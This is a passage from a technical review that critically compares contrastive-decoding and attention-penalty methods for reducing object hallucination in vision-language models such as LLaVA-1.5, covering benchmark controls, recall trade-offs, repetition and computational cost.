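They also asked LLaVA-1.5 how many fruits in a photograph were uncut, and it wrongly answered four. As they added noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then zero, but VCD still answered four. They conclude that noise hides objects and does not induce hallucinations. This seems too general, since Jo and colleagues found far more hallucinated objects in captions of noisy images. Both results could hold, because a model can answer no to a yes-or-no question when it can't make out the object, whereas a caption has to mention something.

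### The constraint and random sampling

The second part of the critique concerns experiments that use sampling. In the cell-phone example, "Yes" had a probability of 8.8 percent. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is below 9.12 percent, a tenth of the 91.2 percent for "No". The model then always answers correctly, without a second pass or any subtraction.

This works only when the model is confident. If the probabilities were 80 and 20 percent, both answers would pass the default constraint, and sampling would still pick the less likely one a fifth of the time. The constraint therefore makes sampling more like greedy decoding, but not equivalent to it.

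Yin and colleagues measured the constraint's effect by applying it on its own. On the random COCO split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 83.6 percent with plain sampling, 85.4 with the constraint and 87.1 with greedy decoding, so the constraint closed about half the gap between plain sampling and greedy decoding. VCD with sampling reached 87.8, so the constraint explains less than half of VCD's gain there. Much of the rest probably comes from the push towards yes, since the share of yes answers rose from 39.8 to 46.4 percent.

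GQA is a better test of the constraint because, on the harder splits, the model isn't biased towards answering "no" and can't improve by answering "yes" more often.

| GQA split | Sampling | Constraint only | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 76.3% |

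On the popular and adversarial splits, the constraint alone matched VCD to within 0.1 points. The paper's text reports a benefit of about 2.5 percent from the constraint, but the gains in this table are 1.2 to 1.6 points. On all six splits of COCO and A-OKVQA, a third source of POPE photographs, ICD had the same accuracy, F1 and share of yes answers as the constraint alone, so its subtraction evidently changed almost nothing for this model.

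Many later results are open to the same objection. LayerCD, introduced by Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, uses the first layer of the image encoder for the reference pass and the last layer for the normal one. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random COCO split from 83.2 to 85.8 percent, but the paper used sampling with β at 0.1 and did not compare the result with greedy decoding. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the constraint alone achieved most of that gain, and greedy decoding achieved a larger one.

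### Sham methods that score as well

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that could not plausibly reduce hallucination. One adds a request to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differ by less than a set amount. If that amount is 0.2 and the two probabilities sum to 1, the model answers yes whenever the probability of yes is above 0.4. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with greedy decoding.

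| Method | COCO random | COCO popular | COCO adversarial | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| Prompt favouring yes | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| Forced yes on close calls | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 76.4% |

The forced yes beat VCD on every COCO split but lost 4.5 points on adversarial GQA questions, where VCD also did worse than the unmodified model. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) likewise describes a built-in bias in the share of yes answers, particularly on A-OKVQA and GQA.

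The sham methods show that a POPE gain of this size is not sufficient evidence of less hallucination, but they do not prove that VCD works the same way. Two methods can reach the same accuracy by correcting answers to different questions, and VCD's subtraction, unlike a fixed rule, could in principle respond to each image. Testing whether it does requires looking at the answers to individual questions.

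### Does the push depend on whether the object is there?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran this test on 9,000 COCO questions from POPE. They measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" in both passes. The difference between the two results is how much the contrastive subtraction adds to the model's preference for "yes".

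They then took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered with yes under greedy decoding. For VCD, there were 3,453 correct answers and 257 hallucinations. A helpful subtraction would push the hallucinations towards no, or at least less towards yes than the correct answers. They measured this with the AUC (or AUROC), which here is the probability that a hallucination is pushed less towards yes than a correct answer. A push unrelated to correctness would give 0.5.

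| Method | AUC | Mean push, hallucinations | Mean push, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed further towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, which includes the chance level of 0.5. ICD pushes hallucinations towards no on average, but only slightly compared with the model's median preference of 3.16 for yes. SID separates correct answers from hallucinations better than the other methods, but mainly by strengthening the correct answers more than the hallucinations.

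A result near 0.5 could also come from an insensitive test. To check this, Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors whether the object was present. They used its output to construct a push against answering "yes" when the object was probably absent. This push had an AUC of about 0.89. They also added small amounts of a selective push to VCD's own and found that the test could detect an addition of size 0.15. VCD's push averaged 3.64, so the test would have detected a useful effect much smaller than VCD's total effect.

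The classifiers could already detect object presence from the normal pass at layer 8, with an AUC of 0.958. Bendre and colleagues argue that the reference pass retains this information too, so the subtraction largely cancels it. This explanation fits ICD, whose reference pass has the intact image and an AUC of 0.940. It fits VCD and SID less well, because their reference passes reached AUCs of only about 0.78 and 0.80 and must have lost some of the information.

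The AUC test is limited to answers that were already "yes". Pushing such an answer further towards "yes" doesn't change it. VCD changes accuracy mostly by turning "no" answers into "yes", and the test doesn't show whether VCD changes the right ones.

### One constant for every question

In a second control, covering all 9,000 questions, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a single number added to the preference for yes on every question. This number contains no information about any image. If VCD's question-by-question adjustments were useful, replacing them with their average should lower accuracy.

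| Method | Accuracy with the subtraction | Accuracy with its average as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49 percent in the VCD comparison. VCD's average push was 1.23, and applying that average to every question gave about 130 more correct answers than VCD. SID also did better with its average, while ICD did slightly worse, by about ten questions. The best single constant, 0.84, reached 86.86 percent, but the researchers chose it on the same questions they used for scoring. The averages give a fairer comparison because they weren't tuned for accuracy.

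This shows that the question-specific parts of VCD and SID do not improve accuracy on this benchmark. The push does vary between questions, though Bendre and colleagues describe it as a uniform shift. VCD's push averaged about 3.6 on the yes answers and 1.23 overall, so it must have averaged about −0.4 on the no answers. The subtraction tends to exaggerate the answer that the model already prefers, much more strongly for yes than for no.

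### Random noise in place of the contrast

POPE doesn't measure hallucination in captions, so Bendre and colleagues also compared CHAIR-S scores on 500 COCO images. VCD, SID and the constraint-only condition all used sampling with β set to 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
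| Constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

For the two newer models, the constraint alone produced more than 90 percent of the improvement that greedy decoding made over sampling, and adding either contrast made the score worse. LLaVA-1.5 is a partial exception because SID beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points. Greedy decoding still scored best on all three models.

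They then kept the constraint but replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the method's own adjustments. With noise matched to VCD, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 51.4, compared with 57.2 for VCD. With noise matched to SID, it was 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID. These are averages of three runs.

The SID comparison is more informative than the VCD one because VCD hardly improved on plain sampling, so there was almost no gain for the noise to reproduce. SID improved on sampling by 5.6 points, and meaningless noise did as well as SID, so that gain doesn't require any information from the reference pass. The noise probably isn't beneficial itself. If the same random number applied to every candidate at a step, the softmax would cancel it and leave only the constraint. If each candidate had its own number, the noise matched to VCD would typically change a candidate's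 score by only 0.38, so the result should again be close to the constraint alone.

The comparison with greedy decoding is incomplete because Bendre and colleagues did not combine the contrast with greedy decoding in captions. Three other tests on LLaVA-1.5 did, but their results conflict. Huo and colleagues found that VCD and SID both lowered CHAIR-S, while in the ASCD paper VCD raised it. Yin and colleagues found that both methods raised it, from 21.6 to 25.4 for VCD and to 24.9 for SID.

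Bendre and colleagues also looked at the object words among the ten most likely candidates at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the subtraction moved most real and most hallucinated objects in the same direction, up or down. SID on LLaVA-1.5 was the clear exception, raising 58.7 percent of the real objects and lowering 61.2 percent of the hallucinated ones.

Only the difference between candidates' scores affects the softmax, so counting rises and falls is a harsh standard. Raising a real object's score by 2 and a false one's by 1 still helps the real one. Measured by that difference, SID favoured real objects on average in all three models, by 0.34 to 0.70, while VCD and ICD showed almost no difference. The average pools candidates from different steps, so it doesn't prove that SID favours the right word when two compete directly. Still, the claim that contrasts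 contain no information about hallucination is too strong for SID.

### Measuring the competition directly

The VCD, ICD and SID teams don't appear to have published a reply to these critiques. The most relevant later work is a benchmark in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures the effect of the subtraction before any constraint or sampling. Each of its 2,000 main questions pairs a COCO photograph with five objects, one present in the photograph and four absent. The model chooses among five letters, and the researchers rotate the options so that every object appears once under each letter.

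For each option, the contrast is its normal logit minus its reference logit. The margin is the contrast for the present object minus the average contrast for the absent ones. A positive margin means the contrast favours the present object. If the contrast is 2 for "kettle", the present object, and averages 0.5 for the absent objects, the margin is 1.5.

They also included AvisC, whose reference pass keeps only the image tokens with unusually high attention and sets the rest to zero. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, which had an accuracy of 71.1 percent without a contrast.

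| Method | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

This independent test supports the critics on VCD. VCD's contrast usually favoured the absent objects, and strengthening it made the answers worse. The other three methods look much better. Their margins come from logits, so neither the constraint nor a preference for answering "yes" can explain them.

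Another possible explanation is that the subtraction only amplifies the model's existing preferences. A reference pass that gives all five options the same logit contains no information, yet with α at 1, subtracting it doubles every difference between the options. The margin is positive whenever the model already rates the right object above the average wrong one. If the right option has a probability of 60 percent and its only serious rival has 40, doubling the logit difference changes these to 69 and 31 percent, which improves sampling but leaves the greedy answer the same.

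Chen, Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not report greedy accuracy, so their gains may partly reflect this kind of sharpening. Their POPE results give some reason to suspect it. With AvisC, the model affirmed 76.0 percent of present objects, up from 74.4 with plain sampling, and 7.0 percent of absent ones, down from 8.1. They interpret this as genuine suppression of hallucination. But the counts that Bendre and colleagues give for the same model and the same three COCO splits imply that plain greedy decoding does better on both measures, at 76.7 and 5.7 percent. The two papers may have worded the questions differently, but the comparison shows why a greedy baseline is needed.

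The results also depend on the model. ICD was designed mainly for models with a Q-Former, but on one of these, the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, its margin was positive on only 5.6 percent of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 percent. AvisC had positive margins on at least 92 percent of questions in every model and question format. But favouring the right object in a multiple-choice question evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate caption. On AMBER, the share of captions containing a hallucination rose from 46.4 percent with sampling to 48.0 with AvisC, while SID lowered it to 39.0.

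### Gains over stronger baselines

The critique of sampling can't explain improvements over greedy decoding or beam search, such as ASCD's large gain over greedy decoding. But ASCD also strengthens attention to the image in the normal pass, so this result doesn't show how much the subtraction contributes. Running the strengthened pass without the subtraction would help separate the two effects.

In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, SAFE, with beam search. SAFE runs the model with the image features set to zero, then penalises text whose probability hardly depends on the image. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, it lowered CHAIR-S from 56.2 to 53.0, but object recall also fell, from 76.4 to 74.6 percent.

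SAFE did much better on MMHal-Bench, where the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 76 to 44 percent. That drop is far larger than switching from sampling to greedy decoding would explain. But the test has only 96 questions and one GPT-based judge, which Zhao and colleagues warn may favour cautious answers.

On POPE, SAFE shows the pattern that Yin and colleagues described. Its accuracy was higher than beam search's on the random split (89.0 versus 86.7 percent) but lower on the adversarial split (82.6 versus 83.6 percent). The published precision and recall imply that, on the adversarial split, the model answered "yes" to 16.8 percent of questions about absent objects with SAFE and 8.9 percent with beam search.

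Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their contrast score identifies hallucinated words in captions. On 50 images, the contrast score had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.380 for the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and they conclude that the contrast is more informative. But an AUROC of 0.380 means that uncertainty usually ranks the words backwards, and reversing that ranking would give 0.620, which is better than the contrast. Removing the image seems to provide a real but weak signal.

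Other researchers have responded by changing the reference pass. In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-made disturbances such as image noise may poorly match the mistakes models actually make. They accept one of the critics' main points but keep the contrast. To credit any gains to the contrast, researchers would still have to show that a better reference pass outperforms both its own average adjustment, applied uniformly, and random noise of the same size.

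### The same controls for attention penalties

No one appears to have run the sham methods, the constant shift or the matched noise on OPERA, PAI or the other attention penalties. The objection about sampling matters less for these penalties, since Huang and colleagues compared OPERA with greedy decoding and beam search, and AttnReal's experiments used greedy decoding. The objection about yes answers may still apply.

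The comparison by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence that OPERA's penalty shifts answers toward yes. On POPE's random split, OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 86.7 percent with beam search to 88.1 percent. On the adversarial split, it lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 82.6 percent, and the implied share of absent objects that the model said were present rose from 8.9 to 15.6 percent. This is close to SAFE's result and resembles VCD's. The comparison doesn't show that adding a constant to the model's preference for yes would work as well as OPERA, but this is now an obvious thing to test. Researchers would only need to record that preference with and without the penalty, then replace the penalty with the average difference.

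For captions, the equivalent of matched noise would be moving the same amount of attention between randomly chosen tokens or heads. Jiang and colleagues came closest to this control when they removed random heads and found that hallucination stayed near its original level. Their result is encouraging for methods that select heads by their effect, but they tested questions with false premises, not descriptions, and removed whole heads instead of reducing the weight on particular tokens.

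## What the methods cost in recall, fluency and computation

Attention penalties and contrastive decoding avoid retraining, but they can make a model leave out real objects, repeat itself or take several times as long to answer. CHAIR does not measure any of these problems.

### Fewer objects, fewer errors

If each object in a caption has a 10 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption that names eight objects has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a caption that names four has a 34 percent chance. Halving the number of objects would therefore lower CHAIR-S, the share of captions with at least one false object, by 23 points, even if the model were no better at recognising what is in the picture. CHAIR-I, the share of named objects that are false, would stay at 10 percent, which would show that the improvement in CHAIR-S came only from naming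 fewer objects.

Stopping a caption early lowers CHAIR-I if later objects are less reliable, as they usually are. If the first four objects each have a 5 percent chance of being false and the next four have a 15 percent chance, stopping after four lowers CHAIR-I from 10 to 5 percent. Both CHAIR scores improve, even though the caption now names an average of 3.8 real objects instead of 7.2, a loss that only recall measures.

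Jana and colleagues report recall for several methods on LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding and a cap of 140 tokens. VDD-None is a form of contrastive decoding whose reference pass has no image.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.8 | 13.0 | 78.9% |
| PAI | 44.3 | 12.6 | 75.0% |
| SPIN | 43.2 | 14.4 | 73.7% |
| VDD-None | 56.8 | 16.6 | 81.8% |

SPIN, which suppresses attention heads that attend little to the image, has the best CHAIR-S here, but its captions name fewer real objects, and a larger share of the objects they name are false. PAI improves CHAIR-S by 3.5 points but loses nearly four points of recall. VDD-None's captions name more real objects but also more false ones.

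Stronger settings can make the trade-off between hallucination and recall much worse. When Jo and colleagues applied their attention guidance only to layers 9 to 16 and raised its strength from 6 to 8, CHAIR-I fell from 11.1 to 5.7, but the captions shrank from 79 words to 46 and F1 fell from 74.8 to 56.6.

### A penalty on object words

Sandhu and colleagues examined this trade-off closely in August 2026, using the 32 LLaVA-1.5 heads they had linked to hallucination. Their decoding penalty lowers the logits of object words when these heads attend weakly to the image. At each step, it calculates g, the share of attention that goes to the image, averaged over the 32 heads. It then changes the logit of every word on a list of COCO objects to

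logit + λ · min(0, g − θ)

The threshold θ is 0.08 and the strength λ is 10. If the heads give the image 5 percent of their attention, each object word loses 0.3. At 8 percent or more, nothing changes.

This penalty is mild. Even if the heads put no attention on the image, an object word loses only 0.8, which cuts its odds against a word that isn't on the list by 55 percent. Every word on the list loses the same amount, so the penalty can't make "oven" overtake "microwave". It can only switch the choice from a word on the list to one that isn't on it and was close behind.

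On 400 COCO images, the penalty alone reduced CHAIR-S from 37.0 to 31.0, so 24 fewer captions contained an error. The captions did not get shorter, averaging 62 words with the penalty and 61 without it. CHAIR-I fell from 15.6 to 14.1, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Sandhu and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that changes only these 32 heads. For each training image, they taught it to prefer a human caption to the model's own hallucinated one. With the adapter and the penalty together, CHAIR-S fell to 23.0 and CHAIR-I to 9.6, but the captions were half as long, at 30 words, and recall fell from 78 to 70 percent. The human captions were short, so the training also taught the model to write less. Most of the improvement came from the adapter, which alone reached a CHAIR-S of 26.5, so the combined result is weak evidence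 of what a decoding method can do without training.

They then compared the methods at three caps on length. The table gives CHAIR-S, with the average number of words in brackets.

| Method | 64 tokens | 80 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.0 (50) | 36.5 (61) | 51.3 (84) |
| SPIN | 30.3 (49) | 36.8 (58) | 47.5 (78) |
| VCD | 29.0 (49) | 38.5 (60) | 51.0 (84) |
| Penalty alone | 26.8 (49) | 31.0 (62) | 49.3 (84) |
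| Penalty and adapter | 21.5 (28) | 23.0 (30) | 21.5 (44) |

The penalty alone reduced CHAIR-S by 5.5 points with an 80-token cap, but by only 1.3 points at 64 tokens and 2.0 at 128. Its headline result is identical to the 80-token result, so it comes from the most favourable of the three caps. Lowering the unmodified model's cap from 80 to 64 tokens reduced CHAIR-S by 8.5 points, more than the penalty did at any cap.

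SPIN's improvement at 128 tokens may also come from its captions being 7 percent shorter, since its CHAIR-I was the same as the unmodified model's. VCD had a higher CHAIR-I than the unmodified model at all three token limits. The confidence intervals extend four or five points either side of each CHAIR-S score, so the differences between SPIN, VCD and the unmodified model are hard to distinguish from chance.

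Sandhu and colleagues point out that the relative benefit of their full method grows from 23 percent at a cap of 64 tokens to 58 percent at 128, and argue that shorter captions can't explain all of it. But the method's captions are still only about half as long as the unmodified model's at every cap. The runs also probably differed in something other than the cap. Under greedy decoding, raising the cap can only add text to the end of a caption, so CHAIR-S can't fall. Yet between 80 and 128 tokens it fell from 23.0 to 21.5 with the full method and from 26.5 to 22.3 with the adapter alone.

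The best evidence that the choice of heads matters comes from a control on a separate set of 200 images. Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. Its CHAIR-S was 40.0, no better than the unmodified model's, compared with 10.0 for the adapter on the selected heads. The difference is large, but it concerns the adapter and not the decoding penalty. Sandhu and colleagues don't report caption lengths for the control. If the adapter shortens the text only when it is trained on the selected heads, the control would show that these heads affect length, but not necessarily how well the text matches the image.

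### Repetition and loops

A caption can mention the right objects and still be badly written. To measure writing quality, Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images with and without an intervention on its attention, using greedy decoding both times.

One measure of repetition is the share of adjacent word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. For example, "a street sign on a pole and a street sign on a wall" has 12 pairs, of which four are repeats, or 33 percent. Another measure is the length of the longest repeated span, which here is five words ("a street sign on a"). The researchers applied these measures to tokens rather than words and averaged the results over all captions.

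| Measure | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Number of different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Repeated pairs | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated span, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

They also report the same result as a fall in the share of distinct pairs, from 90.6 to 84.6 percent.

In the worst cases, the model got stuck in a loop. One description of a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes repeated "rice and rice pilaf with" endlessly. If just five of the 500 captions reached the 512-token cap, they would account for about 90 percent of the extra length. But five captions could raise the average share of repeated pairs by less than one percentage point, and it rose by six, so milder repetition was probably common too.

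Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that directly changing attention pushes the model's internal vectors outside the range it encountered in training. Each head may also have several functions, so a change meant to strengthen the image's influence can disrupt others, such as keeping track of the sentence. They interpret the longer captions as a sign that the model has trouble deciding when to stop.

They add that greedy decoding normally suppresses repetition, so the loops must come from the intervention. That premise is doubtful because greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, is a well-known cause of loops. The comparison is still sound because both sets of captions used greedy decoding. More specifically, the intervention may have weakened attention to the generated text, leaving the model less able to detect that it had already mentioned the rice. But the appendix doesn't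 name the intervention, so it is unclear whether this explanation applies or which other methods would have the same problem.

PAI, which takes attention away from the text, can cause repetition. In an example from Jana and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with PAI describes two sinks, "one on the left side and the other on the right side", and then describes two toilets in the same words. The share of repeated four-word sequences is 0.17, compared with about 0.01 under greedy decoding. They chose this example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often PAI causes repetition.

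OPERA seems to damage the wording much less. Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 1,000 COCO images. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, was 11.67 for OPERA, 11.11 for beam search, 12.72 for greedy decoding and 17.17 for nucleus sampling.

Low perplexity does not rule out loops, because a phrase that keeps repeating is easy to predict. GPT-4's ratings of the same text are more reassuring, with OPERA scoring within 0.02 points of beam search on grammar, fluency and naturalness. This fits the explanation from Zohrabi and colleagues, since OPERA does not change the model's internal computation and chooses among words the model already considers likely. But the two tests used different measures, so running the repetition test on OPERA would make the comparison clearer.

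These methods can also make answers less useful even when the text stays grammatical. Jana and colleagues tested Qwen-VL-Chat on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open-ended questions, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. The model's score fell from 65.5 to 62.7 with PAI, 56.3 with VCD and 50.5 with SPIN. All three methods raised its score on MME, where the answers are yes or no, so tests of that kind may not detect damage to longer answers. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test had only 60 questions and one automatic judge.

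### Time and memory

Greedy decoding runs the model once for each new token, while VCD runs it twice. OPERA checks up to 25 candidates at each step. A graphics processor can handle many of these together, but this takes more memory. Each rollback also discards text that took time to generate.

*ONLY* (2025), which introduces a method that intervenes in a single layer, timed several methods on the same GPU, using LLaVA-1.5 and captions of up to 128 tokens. One of these methods, HALC, contrasts predictions from several views of the image and uses outside tools to locate objects.

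| Method | Time per caption | Compared with regular decoding | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 3.5 s | 1.0 | 14.9 GB |
| VCD | 7.0 s | 2.0 | 15.7 GB |
| M3ID | 7.1 s | 2.0 | 15.6 GB |
| HALC | 22.6 s | 6.5 | 23.1 GB |
| OPERA | 24.7 s | 7.1 | 22.7 GB |

VCD takes twice as long as greedy decoding but needs only 5 percent more memory, because both of its passes use the same model weights. OPERA takes seven times as long as greedy decoding and needs about 50 percent more memory. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) reports similar time ratios on another processor, 2.1 for VCD and 7.6 for OPERA. Neither comparison includes ordinary beam search with five beams, so they don't show how much of OPERA's extra time and memory comes from the beams and how much from the penalty and rollback.

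Huang and colleagues call OPERA a "nearly free lunch" because it needs no extra data or training, but that describes only the setup. For someone who generates millions of captions, a sevenfold increase in computing time could soon cost more than retraining the model once.

Access to attention weights can also require more time and memory. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save both by calculating the output in small blocks and never storing the full grid of weights. OPERA has to read those weights, so it needs either a slower program that returns them or a separate calculation to get them. For a prompt of 650 tokens, the weights of all 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5 come to about 433 million numbers, or nearly 0.9 GB at two bytes each. Methods that edit scores before the softmax, such as PAI, also need a modified attention program. VCD doesn't need one because it uses only the logits.

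PAI is slower than regular decoding because it also runs the model without the image. Jo and colleagues measured it at 2.28 times the time of regular decoding, compared with 1.97 times for VCD. Their own method, which makes the contrast inside one pass, took 1.19 times as long as regular decoding when applied to every layer and 1.05 times as long when applied to the first eight.

However, time per caption makes methods that write shorter captions look faster. The guided captions averaged 72 words and took 3.34 seconds, or about 0.046 seconds per word, while regular decoding took 0.03 seconds per word after rounding. The full method was therefore at least 30 percent slower per word, though this still adds far less time than a second pass would.

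VASparse reduces the computation needed for the contrast by feeding partly masked image vectors straight into the model's output layer to get the reference predictions, skipping all the transformer layers. These predictions are much cruder than those of a full pass, since no layer has combined the image with the text. VASparse also discards tokens that seem unimportant, and Zhuang and colleagues report speeds up to 12.9 times that of HALC.

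All of these methods require control over the model while it runs. The company that runs a closed model could apply them, but customers who use it through a website or programming interface normally can't read or change its attention. They also can't use contrastive decoding if the interface returns only finished text, because the method needs the logits of all plausible next tokens in both passes and control over which token comes next.

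### Intervening only at risky steps

If a correction damages text that was already fine, it may help to apply it only when a hallucination is likely. BRACS, the method from Jana and colleagues, checks the average attention score between the current token and the image in each of layers 12 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5. If the score h is below a threshold τ, which is −5, the method changes the layer's input vector just enough to bring the score back up to τ. The change is

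(τ − h) · v / ‖v‖²

where v is the direction in which the score rises fastest and ‖v‖ is its length. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, v was (3, 4) and the score was −6.5. The squared length of v is 25 and the shortfall is 1.5, so BRACS would add (0.18, 0.24). This raises the score by 0.18 × 3 + 0.24 × 4, which is exactly 1.5.

With greedy decoding, BRACS reduced CHAIR-S from 47.8 to 40.0 and CHAIR-I from 13.0 to 10.9, while recall fell only from 78.9 to 77.3 percent. This was a better tradeoff between hallucination and recall than PAI or SPIN achieved in the same test. BRACS generated 22.1 tokens per second, 80 percent of the speed of greedy decoding alone. It can sum the image tokens' keys once, at the start, and calculate the average attention score from that sum, so it does not need the full matrix of attention weights and should be easier to combine with fast attention implementations.

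The speed comes more from avoiding a second pass than from intervening selectively. On adversarial POPE questions, BRACS left only about 16 percent of the layers it monitors unchanged. Jana and colleagues compared it with a version that always intervenes and found 28 questions, about 1 percent of that split, where the constant version changed a correct yes to no and BRACS did not. They don't report how many questions the constant version did better on.

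BRACS also changes the scores of text tokens, so a higher image score doesn't always give the image a larger share of attention. The choice of layers also matters, since starting at layer 0 instead of layer 12 reduced F1 on the adversarial questions from 83.0 to 59.2. BRACS lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench from 58.2 to 54.8, nearly as large a drop as with PAI.

In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a trained detector to switch contrastive decoding on and off. They had the model describe 5,000 COCO images and recorded its attention before each object word. The detector learned to predict from the preceding stretch of text whether the next object would be false. During generation, it turns contrastive decoding on after its risk score stays above one threshold for several steps, and off after the score stays below a lower one. Using two thresholds prevents constant switching.

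They tested this on 500 COCO images with two recent models. The table gives CHAIR-S, with object recall in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 33.6 (51.2%) | 43.2 (66.9%) |
| Beam search | 30.8 (52.3%) | 30.0 (37.2%) |
| VCD at every step | 35.4 (52.0%) | 44.0 (68.2%) |
| VCD with HALMES | 31.8 (54.1%) | 38.2 (68.3%) |
| AvisC at every step | 38.8 (53.4%) | 43.6 (69.4%) |
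| AvisC with HALMES | 29.0 (52.0%) | 38.4 (69.1%) |

HALMES improved both contrastive methods on both models, with little change in recall. Constant VCD and AvisC did worse than plain nucleus sampling, so part of the gain comes from undoing the damage they caused. On Qwen3-VL, ordinary beam search had a slightly better CHAIR-S than VCD with HALMES, but lower recall. On InternVL3.5, beam search had the lowest CHAIR-S in the table but found only 37 percent of the real objects, which is another reason to read CHAIR-S and recall together.

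HALMES turned the contrast on at about 70 percent of steps, so Hu and colleagues also tried turning it on at a random 70 percent. On 100 images, averaged over five contrastive methods, CHAIR-S was 36.4 with the contrast always on, 36.9 with random switching and 32.4 with HALMES. This is good evidence that the timing matters, but it doesn't show that the contrast is the right remedy at those moments. Using greedy decoding or matched random noise at the flagged steps would help test that.

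The detector may also be relying partly on how late an object appears in the caption. False objects tend to come late, and Hu and colleagues left out of the training data any real objects that followed the first false one, which removed many late, real examples. Comparing the detector with a simple rule that turns the contrast on after a fixed number of tokens would show how much the attention features add.

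HALMES was slightly slower than using contrastive decoding at every step. If it skipped the second pass at 30 percent of steps, it should have taken about 15 percent less time. Hu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the detector, but the expected saving is also missing, which suggests that their software still performs most of the second pass's computation.

The detector also needs training for each model. The false alarm rate of a detector trained on InternVL3.5 rose from 12.9 to 34.2 percent when it was used on Qwen3-VL. False alarms seem to matter. In a small AMBER test, setting the thresholds to allow a false alarm rate of 10 percent instead of 5 raised the share of hallucinated captions from 31 to 46 percent.

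## How the two families compare on hallucination benchmarks

CHAIR and POPE scores depend on the images, the prompt, the length cap and the decoding strategy, so comparisons are useful when one team ran both an attention penalty and contrastive decoding under the same conditions. Four tests of LLaVA-1.5's captions come close to this. All four include VCD, a contrastive decoding method, and OPERA, which applies an attention penalty to candidate text. Three also include PAI, which boosts attention to the image. PAI is a hybrid because it also subtracts the model's text-only predictions, but that step has little effect on LLaVA-1.5.

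### Captions from LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Zheng and Chen compared PAI with OPERA under beam search and with VCD under nucleus sampling. Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran each method with the decoding strategy it was designed for. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* also reports recall and F1, and includes VAR, which rescales attention using statistics from the middle layers. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) report recall and average caption length in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*. They trained LLaVA-1.5 a little further before testing it, so their scores are for a variant of the model.

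In the table, the first number in each pair is the score without the method and the second is the score with it.

| Test | Method | Decoding | CHAIR-S | F1 | Object recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zheng and Chen | OPERA | Beam | 46.4 → 44.6 | – | – | Cap of 512 |
| Liu, Zheng and Chen | PAI | Beam | 46.4 → 21.8 | – | – | Cap of 512 |
| Liu, Zheng and Chen | VCD | Nucleus | 58.2 → 51.8 | – | – | Cap of 512 |
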